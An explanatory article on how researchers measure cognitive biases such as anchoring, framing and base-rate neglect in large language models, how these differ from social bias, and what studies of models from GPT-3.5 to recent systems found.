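# Cognitive biases in large language models: systematic departures from standards of reasoning, as distinct from social bias

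## What a cognitive bias is and how it is measured in a language model

A cognitive bias is a departure from a stated standard of reasoning that recurs in the same direction. The term comes from psychology, where it covers regular errors in how people estimate quantities, judge probabilities and choose between options. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also depart from such standards in regular ways, and researchers test them with problems that psychologists wrote for people. Social bias is a separate fault, in which a model treats or portrays people differently because of the group they belong to.

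Most of this research goes back to the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who argued in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) that people answer hard questions about probability and quantity using a few mental shortcuts, or heuristics. These shortcuts are useful but lead to predictable errors. Tversky and Kahneman compared them to judging distance by eye. People assume that a blurred object is further away than a sharp one, which is usually right, but it leads them to overestimate distances in poor visibility and underestimate them on a clear day.

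One of their experiments shows all the parts of the definition. Subjects read short personality sketches, supposedly drawn at random from a group of 100 engineers and lawyers, and gave the probability that each sketch described an engineer. Half the subjects were told that the group held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and the other half that it held 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. If a sketch fits engineers *L* times as well as it fits lawyers, then by Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on evidence, the odds of "engineer" should be *L* × 70/30 in the first condition and *L* × 30/70 in the second. The first odds should therefore be (7/3)², or about 5.44, times the second whatever the value of *L*, so the experimenters did not need to know how informative any sketch was. The subjects gave essentially the same probabilities in both conditions.

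Here the standard is Bayes' theorem and the departure is the missing factor of 5.44. When a sketch carried no information, subjects answered 0.5 in both conditions, although the right answers were 0.7 and 0.3. The first answer was too low and the second too high, but the errors had a consistent direction because both leaned towards ignoring the make-up of the group.

Baron (2012), in *The point of normative models in judgment and decision making*, defines bias as a systematic rather than random deviation from a normative model (a standard for evaluating judgments). Baron adds that the standard needs its own justification, usually a philosophical or mathematical one. If researchers derived it from what people do, assuming that people are rational, they would be likely to conclude that people are rational.

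### The standards

Five standards matter most for the tests on language models.

- Logical validity: an argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. "All the keys in this drawer are brass; this key is brass; so it came from this drawer" is invalid, because there may be brass keys elsewhere.
- The probability axioms: probabilities lie between 0 and 1, and those of mutually exclusive outcomes add up to no more than 1. Baron's example of a violation is someone who gives X a 0.6 chance of winning a competition and Y a 0.7 chance.
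- Bayes' theorem: evidence multiplies the prior odds of a claim by how much likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Prior odds of 1 to 9 and evidence three times likelier under the claim give odds of 3 to 9, a probability of 0.25.
- Expected utility: weight the value of each outcome by its probability, add up, and take the option with the highest total. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, an even chance of losing €10 or winning €20 (worth €5 on average) beats a two-thirds chance of the loss and a one-third chance of the win (worth nothing on average), for someone who cares only about money.
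- Invariance: the answer should stay the same when only irrelevant features of the question change, such as its wording or the order of the options. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, give the case of two treatments, one with a 10% mortality rate and the other with a 90% survival rate. The figures are equivalent, yet most people will lean towards the second.

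All five standards test internal consistency, meaning whether answers agree with each other or with information given in the question. A standard of accuracy tests whether an answer matches a fact about the world, such as the population of a city. A set of answers can meet one kind of standard and fail the other. For example, Tversky and Kahneman describe a gambler who thinks tails becomes more likely with every head in a row. The gambler's probabilities may be consistent with each other even though they are wrong about how coins behave.

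Accuracy often can't be measured because, as Baron points out, the right answer to a decision usually depends on the values of whoever is deciding. For example, there is no established correct answer to whether a hospital should prefer a safe treatment to a risky one. Researchers can still check whether the choice changes when the same treatments are described in different words.

*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the term more narrowly, counting only systematic, reproducible deviations from correct answers that a researcher can compute. Its benchmark is looser for judgment tasks, which include anchoring (the pull of an estimate towards a number mentioned beforehand). These tasks use a sensible standard of consistency, treating the model's answer without the number as "correct".

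### How a language model comes to give an answer

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large collection of text. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that the resulting model continues a text but does not yet answer questions. Next, in instruction tuning, developers train the model to imitate good responses to requests. In preference training, they use comparisons between answers to reward the kind that human or automated raters prefer.

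Many current models also go through extra reinforcement learning (training by reward). *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes reasoning models as models that, after this training, automatically write out intermediate steps before the final answer. Part of the reward can come from a program that checks the outcome, such as whether a mathematical answer is right. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an open model that was fine-tuned on long worked-out solutions, then given preference training, and then trained by reinforcement learning on tasks with and without checkable answers.

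The prompt is the text that a user or researcher gives the model. The model uses it to compute a probability for every possible next token, the software picks one, and the process repeats. The software usually picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, which is called sampling, so the same prompt can produce "30%" on one run and "40%" on the next. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the software always picks the most likely token.

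Researchers can ask the same model both versions of a question, hundreds of times each, because a model without stored memory starts afresh with every new conversation. Psychologists lack this advantage. A person cannot forget having answered a question, as Wang (2025) notes in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, so the engineer-and-lawyer experiment needed different subjects for each condition.

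### Matched prompts and the bias score

The basic instrument is a pair of prompts that ask the same question and differ only in the feature suspected of causing the bias. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, built 30,000 such pairs, covering 30 biases in 200 management scenarios. In one of their anchoring tests, a marketing manager has to allocate a budget to promoting a new service. The control version asks what level to choose, with eleven options from 0% to 100%. The treatment version first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87%, then asks the same question with the same options. The model answers each version in a separate call, so the first answer cannot influence the second. Malberg and colleagues also reversed the order of the options in a random half of the tests, because models tend to favour certain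 positions in a list.

They then turn each pair of answers into a bias score. In its most common form the score is

*k* × (*a*₁ − *a*₂) / max(*a*₁, *a*₂)

where *a*₁ is the control answer, *a*₂ the treatment answer, and *k* is +1 or −1, set so that a positive score means a shift in the expected direction. The score runs from −1 to 1, and zero means no shift.

In an invented example, three models estimate what percentage of households in a town own a bicycle. The true figure is 40. Each model answers five times without an anchor and five times with one, a question asking whether the figure is above or below 90. A high anchor should pull answers up, so *k* is −1. The score here uses the mean answers.

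| Invented model | Answers without anchor | Mean | Answers with anchor | Mean | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30, 40, 30, 20, 30 | 30 | 50, 40, 60, 50, 50 | 50 | 0.40 |
| B | 10, 70, 40, 20, 60 | 40 | 70, 10, 30, 80, 20 | 42 | 0.05 |
| C | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 0 |

Model A shows anchoring. Its mean rises by 20 points, and 20/50 gives 0.40. Chance is unlikely to explain the rise, which is more than four times the standard error of the difference. That standard error, about 4.5 points for model A, is roughly how far the gap between two means of five answers would stray through sampling alone. Model A's mean is 10 points too low without the anchor and 10 points too high with it, so a researcher who looked only at the size of the average error would find the two versions equally good and miss the anchoring.

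Model B is noisy. Its answers are all over the place, but the mean moves by only 2 points against a standard error of 18. Five answers per version cannot rule out a moderate anchoring effect in a model this erratic; they just give no evidence of one. Model C has the fact wrong. It is 30 points off every time, further from the truth on average than either of the others, and the anchor makes no difference to it. That is ignorance. (A steady error of this kind could count as a bias against a standard of accuracy, if it recurred in the same direction over many questions. It is not anchoring.)

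### Noise and incapacity in real tests

Malberg and colleagues included a dummy "model" that picks options at random. Its scores averaged close to zero on the biases tested because shifts up and shifts down cancel. With the plus and minus signs removed, its average was 0.54, higher than those of the 20 real models, which ranged from 0.32 to 0.41. Large inconsistencies therefore don't prove bias, and ranking models by unsigned scores partly ranks them by how erratic they are.

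A low bias score can also mislead. The smallest model in the study, Llama 3.2 1B, scored 0.15 on anchoring against an average of 0.39, but it failed to choose any option in 33% of the tests. Malberg and colleagues suspect that its behaviour had little to do with good reasoning, and it would be odd to call such a model less biased in any way that matters to users. A bias score should come with evidence that the model can do the task.

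Wang splits the total variance of a test result into the variance from different answers to the same question and the variance from the choice of questions. Averaging over repeated answers reduces only the first. From a thousand answers to the bicycle question, we would learn how model A responds to that question, but little about anchoring in general. Measuring anchoring in general requires many different questions, which is why Malberg and colleagues wrote 1,000 tests for each bias.

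Pairing helps with this because a question's difficulty largely cancels out when both sides of a comparison use the same question. Wang considers two models that are each about 50% accurate on a programming test of 164 questions. The gap between them must be about 11 percentage points to be statistically significant if the analysis ignores pairing, but 2 to 4 points are enough with both pairing and averaging. The same reasoning applies to comparing two versions of a prompt.

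Malberg and colleagues and Huang and colleagues set the temperature to zero, which makes results easier to reproduce but does not remove the underlying noise. Wang calls the method brittle, since it works only for the exact same model, and small choices such as prompt formatting add variation. A single answer at temperature zero may also reflect a near tie between two options. The main protection against this noise is the large number of test items.

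Studies also report results in different units. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025), a study of eight biases in 45 models with more than 2.8 million responses, reports that models behaved in line with a bias in 17.8% to 57.3% of the situations tested. These percentages are shares of cases, so they cannot be compared with a score of 0.40, which measures the size of a shift.

### Behaviour, not mental process

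Tversky and Kahneman claimed both that people's judgments depart from standards of reasoning and that certain mental shortcuts cause these departures. Matched prompts test only the first kind of claim. In *Machine Psychometrics*, Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) defend applying the measurements to models without adopting the psychological explanations. They argue that the logic of measurement remains useful even though the mechanisms in a model differ from those in a person, and that a model can be suggestible without holding beliefs. A model's bias can also run in the opposite direction from the human one. Malberg and colleagues tested models for status-quo bias, the human preference for leaving things as they are, and the models scored strongly negative on average, meaning that their answers favoured change.

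Huang and colleagues looked inside models by training simple classifiers on their internal activations, the numbers a model computes while processing text. The classifiers had to distinguish between paired prompts that encouraged or discouraged reliance on a shortcut, and they were right 97.8% of the time on average. Since the two prompts contain different instructions, much of that accuracy may come from detecting the instructions rather than a bias. A more informative result is that bias scores fell by 26% to 32% when the researchers adjusted the activations along the directions they had found, which suggests that those directions affect the answers. Neither experiment tested whether anything similar happens in people.

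## How cognitive bias differs from social bias

Language models pick up both stereotypes and reasoning errors from the way words occur together in their training text, but Dentella and colleagues treat them as two types of bias. Social stereotypes, in their account, are attitudes that people absorb from their culture. A model shows one when it links women's names more closely to words about family and men's names more closely to words about careers. A model can pick up a stereotype that no text states outright. If "philosopher" appears near men's names more often than near women's, a model asked to describe a philosopher will probably describe a man. Cognitive biases, by contrast, are departures from normative reasoning, as in their example of the two equivalent treatments.

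*Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (Lou and Sun, 2024) attributes demographic bias to social and cultural influences, and cognitive bias to the way people process information. This distinction is hard to apply to a model, which acquires both kinds of bias from text. The causes may not be separate in people either. *Exploring Cognitive Bias Impact, Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Gutiérrez-Mandingorra, Heras and colleagues) suggests that cognitive biases may underlie many discriminatory ones.

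It is easier to classify a bias by how researchers test for it. One criterion is whether the model's answer violates fair treatment of groups, which indicates social bias, or sound reasoning, which indicates cognitive bias. The other is whether the researcher varied someone's group membership or an irrelevant cue, such as wording or order. In clear cases, both criteria give the same classification.

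### A loan file in four versions

Suppose a bank uses a language model to approve or reject loan applications. A researcher takes 1,000 applications and prepares four versions of each, which differ only in the applicant's name and the wording of the repayment record. The name suggests either group A or group B. The record reads either "46 of 48 instalments on time" or "2 of 48 instalments late", which describe the same history. The approval rates in this table are invented.

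| | "46 of 48 on time" | "2 of 48 late" | Effect of rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name from group A | 70% | 58% | −12 points |
| Name from group B | 64% | 40% | −24 points |
| Effect of changing the name | −6 points | −18 points | Interaction: −12 points |

Changing the name lowers approval by 6 points under one wording and 18 under the other, an average of 12. This is social bias because applicants with the same record get different treatment because of their group. Rewording the record lowers approval by 12 points for group A and 24 for group B, an average of 18. This is a cognitive bias, a framing effect that violates the standard of invariance.

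The interaction is the difference between the two name effects, −18 − (−6) = −12. The difference between the two rewording effects is also −12. If the effects simply added up, the model would approve 70 − 6 − 12 = 52% of the files with both changes. It approves 40%, so the negative wording lowers group B's approval rate by an extra 12 percentage points.

A test that used only one wording could therefore give the wrong result. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), a report from the US standards agency NIST, cites a rule of thumb from American employment guidelines. Enforcement agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. If we apply this rule to loans, the model passes under the positive wording (64/70 is 0.91) and fails under the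 negative one (40/58 is 0.69).

Interactions are also harder to measure. If we treat all answers as independent, the standard error of the interaction here is about 3 points, compared with 1.5 for the average name effect, so a researcher would need four times as many files to measure the interaction as precisely.

If a name has no bearing on repayment, an answer that changes with the name violates invariance, so it can be both unfair and badly reasoned. But fairness and good reasoning can also conflict. If people in group B have in fact defaulted more often, even among applicants with the same record, then group membership is evidence, and a lender who follows Bayes' theorem would use it. The lender would still be treating an individual less favourably than similar individuals because of a trait such as race, which is roughly how Schwartz and colleagues define disparate treatment in American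 law.

A purely cognitive bias can also harm a group. A model might ignore names but have an approval rate 20 percentage points lower for files with the negative wording. If loan officers use that wording in 80% of group B's files and 20% of group A's, the wording alone puts group B's approval rate 12 points below group A's. The legal term for this is disparate impact, which Schwartz and colleagues describe as a neutral-looking practice that disproportionately harms a protected group.

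### Studies that measure both

In the closest real counterpart to the loan example, *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on credit files, job applications and emergency-room cases that differed only in the person's name. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Ratings for Black names were 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale, but this difference was not significant after the correction.

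The same models also responded to list order, an irrelevant cue. When they ranked four candidates, the one listed first gained 0.11 positions. This effect is 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect on the rankings, although the data cannot establish that the position effect is larger. The study's null results have the tightest bounds for hiring. For rankings in lending and triage, the study could have missed a penalty as large as the one reported in earlier work.

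Vohra and Ravikiran also tested an interaction like the one in the loan table by rewording the instructions for some of the hiring cases. At first the rewording seemed to reverse the gap between Black and white names, with a difference of −0.32 points, but the two groups of names had been attached to different applications. On applications that both groups shared, the interaction was −0.01, indistinguishable from zero. All four cells of such a table therefore have to contain the same applications.

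Results for older and smaller models are less reassuring. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés in male and female versions. Each model played both an ordinary recruiter and a senior expert. The male version got the higher average estimate in all ten combinations of model and role, by 1% to 2.8%.

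However, besides the name, title and pronouns, the male versions also used words like "decisive", and the female ones words like "empathetic". In a follow-up with 300 résumés and four models, Keita and colleagues varied the wording separately from the name, title and pronouns. Male-coded wording raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role, while a male name, title and pronouns did so in four. The wording effect is hard to classify. These adjectives don't specify a gender, and an employer might think decisiveness worth paying for. But if people tend to describe men and women in these different terms, a model that gives higher estimates for male-coded wording will produce a pay gap even when names don't affect its estimates.

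Lim, Kim and Whang (2026), in *DeFrame*, measure the interaction between framing and social bias. Their "framing disparity" is the social bias score under positive wording minus the score under negative wording. One of their tests uses BBQ, a set of questions about people from different groups. They chose the questions that leave out the information needed to answer, so the right answer is "unknown". Across eight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, bias was on average about twice as large under negative wording as under positive wording. For questions about disability, Llama 3.2 3B scored −13.3 under positive wording and 28.1 under negative wording, where zero means no bias and a positive score follows the stereotype. The average of the two scores, 7.4, is closer to zero than either and does not show that the bias changed direction.

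However, all eight models gave more harmful answers under positive wording on a different test, which measured whether they go along with prompts that contain stereotypes. It is also unclear whether the paired questions are equivalent. Lim and colleagues illustrate the idea with "men are more rational than women" and "women are more emotional than men", but someone could accept one and reject the other. If the two wordings differ in meaning, a model can answer them differently without violating invariance.

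A social cue can also change the size of a cognitive bias. Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to choose whom to hire in six occupations. For a nursing job, one candidate had three years' experience in clinical decisions and six in patient care, and the other had six and three. The researchers then added a decoy with two and five years, who was worse than the first candidate on both counts but better than the second on patient care. Under a rule that choice theorists call regularity, adding an option should never make an existing one more likely to be chosen. Yet across the six occupations, the decoy generally made both models more likely to pick the candidate who was better than the decoy on both counts. In GPT-3.5, the size of the effect also depended on whether the decoy and that candidate had the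 same gender.

A model that shows little cognitive bias does not necessarily show little social bias. Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B for both. Qwen's answers shifted least on judgment tasks such as anchoring, by 2.7 percentage points compared with 4.3 for GPT-4o-mini and 7.7 for Llama. But Qwen was the least accurate on the ambiguous questions in BBQ, a test of social bias, scoring 83% while the others scored about 90%. Three models are too few to establish a general pattern.

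### Borderline cases

Some test sets count stereotyping as a cognitive bias. Malberg and colleagues included it among the 30 biases they tested because they started from a popular chart of 188 cognitive biases and mostly kept those that management research mentions most often. In their stereotyping test, the model estimates a characteristic of a group of people. The treatment version names the group ("Muslims", for example), but the control version does not. The model counts as stereotyping if its answer changes from an untypical characteristic in the control version to a stereotypical one in the treatment version.

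This is social bias by the two questions above. The researchers varied group membership, and no rule of reasoning requires the same answer in both versions, because who the people are may be relevant. Any objection to the answer would be about how it portrays the group. Malberg and colleagues warn that the stereotypes in their data, which GPT-4o wrote, are often mild or neutral, so the data cannot be used to assess more harmful ones.

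In-group bias, the favouring of one's own group, is also on their list, and could be cognitive or social depending on whether the group is a project team or an ethnicity. Their test for "not invented here" syndrome has the same ambiguity. The model rates a proposal that comes either from a colleague on its own team or from an outsider, who may belong to another organisation, discipline or country. Marking down a proposal because it came from another department is a reasoning error if the source has no bearing on its quality, but doing so because the colleague works in a particular foreign country may also be unfair treatment by nationality. An average score over all these versions therefore combines cognitive and social bias.

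Huang and colleagues classify BBQ under cognitive biases. This is reasonable, since a model that names the stereotyped person when the scenario gives no grounds for it has drawn a conclusion without evidence. But the answer also portrays a group unfairly, so it is a social bias too. Adding scenarios of the same form about people with no group labels could separate the two problems. A model that guesses just as often in those scenarios has a general problem with admitting uncertainty, while one that guesses mainly when groups are involved, and follows the stereotype, has a social bias.

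The representativeness heuristic is the habit of judging how likely someone is to belong to a category by how closely they resemble a typical member. It often relies on stereotypes. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiment with engineers and lawyers, the personality sketches influenced people's judgments because people have an idea of what engineers are like. The Linda problem, a test of probability judgment, uses a similar sketch. The error in the engineer experiment was still cognitive, because people ignored how many engineers the group contained, which would have been a mistake even if their picture of engineers had been accurate. A researcher could use the same sketches to test for social bias by keeping the group's make-up the same and changing the name from a man's to a woman's.

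Following a majority more than the evidence warrants is a cognitive bias, even though the cue is what other people think, because the standard concerns evidence and nobody is treated worse because of their group. How much weight a majority deserves depends on how its members reached their view. Suppose three people each have a 60% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. If they judge independently and agree, the odds that they are right are 1.5³, or about 3.4 to 1, which is a probability of 77%. If two of them copied the third, the probability stays at 60%.

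In the test by Malberg and colleagues, the majority supports one opinion in the first version and the opposite opinion in the second. A model shows the bandwagon effect if it sides with the majority both times. The average score was 0.33, though some of that may be reasonable deference, since the majority might have relevant information. Gutiérrez-Mandingorra and colleagues avoid much of this problem by using 937 yes–no questions with known answers and adding a sentence that attributes the wrong answer to the majority. Some of the questions are logic puzzles about who is lying, and popular opinion should not change the answer to a puzzle that contains everything needed to solve it.

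### Why the remedies differ

Dentella and colleagues argue that developers can reduce social bias by balancing their data sets, whereas cognitive biases are harder to correct because they pervade language and someone has to choose what the corrected answer should be. (They also question whether developers should remove cognitive biases at all.)

In the loan example, balancing the training data could remove the effect of the applicant's name but not the effect of the wording. Suppose developers retrain the model on files in which names from both groups appear equally often with each kind of record and each decision. If this works perfectly, approval might settle at 67% for both groups under the positive wording and 49% under the negative one, which is still an 18-point difference. To remove that difference, the developers would need different data, such as pairs of equivalent descriptions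 with the same decision attached.

Base rates are harder still, because the right answer should change with the make-up of the group, as in the engineer experiment. A training set with equal numbers of engineers and lawyers might teach the model that half of any such group are engineers, which is wrong in both conditions. Balancing examples across groups does not teach the model to combine the base rate with the evidence, as Bayes' theorem requires.

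Prompt instructions don't work equally well for both kinds of bias. Huang and colleagues found that debiasing prompts improved accuracy on the social questions by 5.9% but reduced it on the judgment tasks by 4.4%. Lim and colleagues found that existing prompts for reducing social bias often lowered the average bias without closing the gap between positively and negatively worded questions. In their own method, the model restates the question in the opposite framing, writes itself a guideline for answering both versions fairly, and revises its first answer. On BBQ, this cut the bias score by 93% and the framing gap by 92% on average, but it takes four calls to the model per question.

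### Other meanings of "bias"

Statistical bias is any systematic distortion of a result, so the term can cover cognitive bias, social bias and the error of a badly calibrated thermometer. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* (Grander, Mosub and Kordova, 2026) defines hallucinations, or invented facts, as fluent statements that conflict with the input or with reality. Hallucinations need not err in any particular direction. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It overlaps with cognitive bias when a user's opinion sways the answer without adding any evidence.

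Policy documents may use "cognitive bias" for errors made by people rather than by models. Schwartz and colleagues list anchoring and confirmation bias under "human bias", which covers the judgment of those who design, deploy and use AI systems.

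## Framing and choices under risk

A patient shows a framing effect if they accept an operation when the surgeon quotes a 90% survival rate but refuse it when the surgeon quotes a 10% mortality rate. This violates invariance, the principle that equivalent descriptions of a choice should lead to the same decision.

*Cognitive Biases and Artificial Intelligence* (Wang and Redelmeier, 2024), an early medical test, had GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro act as clinicians. The models recommended surgery for lung cancer 75% of the time when given survival statistics, and less often when given mortality statistics. Both models are now several generations old.

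### The same gamble as a gain and as a loss

In 1979 Kahneman and Tversky published a pair of problems that test invariance with money. In the first, people receive 1,000 and then choose between an even chance of winning another 1,000 and a certain gain of 500. In the second, they receive 2,000 and choose between an even chance of losing 1,000 and a certain loss of 500. The final amounts are identical:

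| | Gamble (each outcome has probability 0.5) | Sure option |
|---|---|---|
| Given 1,000, choosing between gains | 1,000 + 1,000 = 2,000, or 1,000 + 0 = 1,000 | 1,000 + 500 = 1,500 |
| Given 2,000, choosing between losses | 2,000 − 0 = 2,000, or 2,000 − 1,000 = 1,000 | 2,000 − 500 = 1,500 |

Most people take the sure option in the first problem and the gamble in the second.

Expected utility theory rules this out for anyone who has a definite preference between the two options. The theory assigns a utility *u* to a person's total wealth, not to the latest gain or loss. If the person already owns *w*, the gamble is worth ½*u*(*w* + 1,000) + ½*u*(*w* + 2,000) in both problems, and the sure option is worth *u*(*w* + 1,500) in both. Someone who prefers the sure option in one problem must therefore prefer it in the other.

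The shape of *u* determines which option that is. If each extra unit of money adds less utility than the one before, going from 1,000 to 1,500 adds more utility than going from 1,500 to 2,000, so the sure option is better. Someone who cares only about the average amount is indifferent, since both options average 1,500, and could switch without being inconsistent. But indifference would not explain why most people switch in the same direction.

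Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky proposed in the same paper, describes how people actually choose. They judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, which here is the sum they have just received. They are less sensitive to changes farther from that point, so the first 500 matters more than the second. In a simple version, a gain of *x* has the value *x*^σ, with σ between 0 and 1, and a loss of *x* has the value −λ*x*^σ, with λ greater than 1 because losses hurt more than equal gains please.

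If σ = 0.5, a sure gain of 500 is worth √500, or 22.4, while an even chance of gaining 1,000 is worth half of √1,000, or 15.8, so the sure gain is preferred. For losses of the same size, the values are −22.4λ and −15.8λ, so the gamble is preferred. Loss aversion does not cause this reversal, because λ multiplies both values. In the full theory, people also overweight small probabilities and underweight moderate and large ones.

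### Rational and human-like answers in older models

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave this pair of gambles and 15 other psychology questions to twelve models from 2022 to 2024. They took three models from each of four families: a large one, a smaller one of the same generation and an older one.

- OpenAI: GPT-4, GPT-4o (which they treat as the smaller model) and GPT-3.5 Turbo
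- Anthropic: Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 2
- Google: Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.0 Pro
- Meta: Llama 3 70B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 70B

Six of the questions concern preferences. The pair of gambles tests diminishing sensitivity, and two more questions test loss aversion and probability weighting. The others cover narrow framing (deciding about one gamble without considering another), ambiguity aversion (avoiding options with unknown probabilities) and hyperbolic discounting (being more impatient about the near future than about the distant future).

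Of the ten belief questions, three are on neglect of sample size, two on overconfidence, and one each on base rates, anchoring, confirmation bias, the gambler's fallacy and the conjunction fallacy. The conjunction fallacy is judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone.

Bini and colleagues collected 100 answers to each question from each model. They classified an answer as rational if it agreed with expected utility or correct statistical reasoning, as human-like if it repeated the usual human error, and as "other" if it did neither. The table gives the number of questions on which significantly more than half of a large model's answers fell into one of these categories.

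| Large model | Preferences: rational (of 6) | Preferences: human-like (of 6) | Beliefs: rational (of 10) | Beliefs: human-like (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

On the pair of gambles, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro showed the same pattern as people in all 100 answers. Llama 3 70B always chose the sure option in both problems.

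The large, newer models gave rational answers less often than the older or smaller models on questions about preferences, but more often on questions about beliefs. Compared with the older models, they were 23 percentage points less likely to answer preference questions rationally and 41 points more likely to answer belief questions rationally. The corresponding differences from smaller models of their own generation were 33 and 24 points. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one preference question, Claude 3 Haiku to three and Claude 3 Opus to four. Gemini 1.0 Pro got two belief questions right, Gemini 1.5 Flash five and Gemini 1.5 Pro all ten.

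Six preference questions are few from which to infer a trend, and repeating each one 100 times added little because most of the large models' scores were 0% or 100%. The scoring is also stricter than invariance requires. For the pair of gambles, a model counts as rational only if it chooses the sure option in both problems. A model that gambled both times would be classed as "other", even though a person who enjoys risk could make those choices without violating expected utility. Bini and colleagues also put both problems into one prompt, so the first answer could have influenced the second despite the instruction to treat them separately.

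They also ran two tasks closer to finance, using the six models that could read charts. In one, which tested beliefs, a model saw 40 values of a random series and forecast the next ones, over five rounds. Each value in the series was a fraction ρ of the previous value plus random noise, so ρ measures how long a shock persists. The smaller models' forecasts implied too high a ρ, especially when the true ρ was low, an error people also make. The large models were about right one step ahead but made the same error five steps ahead. Telling them what kind of process generated the series made their one-step forecasts worse, although the same information had made no difference to people in the original experiment.

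The other task tested preferences. Each model received 1,000 charts of share prices and, for each share, divided 1,000 units between that share and a safe account. People in the original study invested more when the visually striking parts of a chart showed high returns. Bini and colleagues found that large models responded more positively than small ones to high returns in those parts. This held on two measures in each of three model families, though one of the six differences was not significant.

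They describe this as more human-like investing, which is generous. The small models mostly leaned the opposite way from people. The large models did so less, but if we add the reported coefficients together, they still lean slightly that way in four of the six cases.

Models gave slightly more rational answers when the prompt began by asking them to think of themselves as rational investors using expected utility. Averaged over all twelve models, rational answers rose by 4.3 points on preferences and 3.3 points on beliefs, though the second increase was only marginally significant. Asking the models to act as ordinary retail investors lowered rational answers on preferences by 3.9 points and had no clear effect on beliefs.

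On the three questions linked to prospect theory, adding a four-step recipe for calculating expected utility to the rational-investor prompt produced no significant change. Adding a summary of prospect theory, with a warning to avoid the mistakes it describes, cut rational answers by 29 points. Bini and colleagues attribute the drop to information overload. Describing the human mistakes in detail may instead have made the model more likely to repeat them, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

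To explain why newer and larger models become more human-like about preferences and more rational about beliefs, Bini and colleagues conjecture that preference training pulls the models towards what human raters like, while more data and computing power help them with statistics. They did not test either idea. The models they tested differ in size, data and architecture as well as in preference training, and all of them are now old, so the trend may not have continued.

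### Framing in models of 2025 and 2026

In November 2026, Chandramouli and Gernand tested six models on a problem with the same structure as the gambles, in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*. An outbreak threatens 600 people. One programme saves 200 for certain, and the other has a 1-in-3 chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves no one. The loss version describes the first programme's outcome as 400 certain deaths. Three more scenarios concerned a reserve fund, storm damage and a wildfire. Every scenario appeared in both wordings, and each model made 120 choices per wording.

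| Model | Safe choices, gain wording | Safe choices, loss wording | Gap in points | Gap after reading up to four cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% | 60 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 | 7 |

All six models chose the safe option less often under the loss wording, as people do. The effects are large, but their size depends on how the scenarios are phrased. When Chandramouli and Gernand compared the original wording of the four scenarios with two paraphrases, the effect varied by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model.

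The last column comes from runs in which the model could first read up to four of seven cards with more details about the options. The gap shrank in five models, but most of the cards counted against the gamble, so they may have pushed the models towards the safe option without making them less sensitive to wording.

Chandramouli and Gernand also gave the scenarios to 198 students. Those who opened at most one card chose the safe option 19 percentage points more often in the gain scenarios than in the loss scenarios. The students always saw the gain scenarios first, and the gain and loss scenarios covered different topics, so this figure is not comparable with the gaps in the table.

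All six models answered directly, and the researchers switched off Gemini's reasoning step. They cite Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) for the finding that reasoning models are largely insensitive to framing. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* did report this, along with a framing effect in conversational models, after giving three pairs of gambles to 20 models and 360 people. But its gain and loss versions describe different outcomes. In one pair, the gain version offers an 80% chance of winning 5,000 or a certain 3,500, and the loss version offers an 80% chance of losing 5,000 or a certain loss of 3,500. Kahneman and Tversky's problems make up the difference with a larger starting sum in the loss version, but these gambles do not, so invariance doesn't require the same choice in both versions.

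Their consistency score is highest when a chooser switches options between the two versions. This suits someone maximising the average payoff, who would take the gamble on gains (4,000 on average against 3,500) and the certain loss on losses. But a cautious person who takes the certain amount both times gets the worst possible score, even though those choices don't violate expected utility theory. Someone who takes the sure gain and then gambles on the loss, as prospect theory predicts, gets a perfect score. That may be why the people in the experiment seemed less sensitive to framing than the conversational models.

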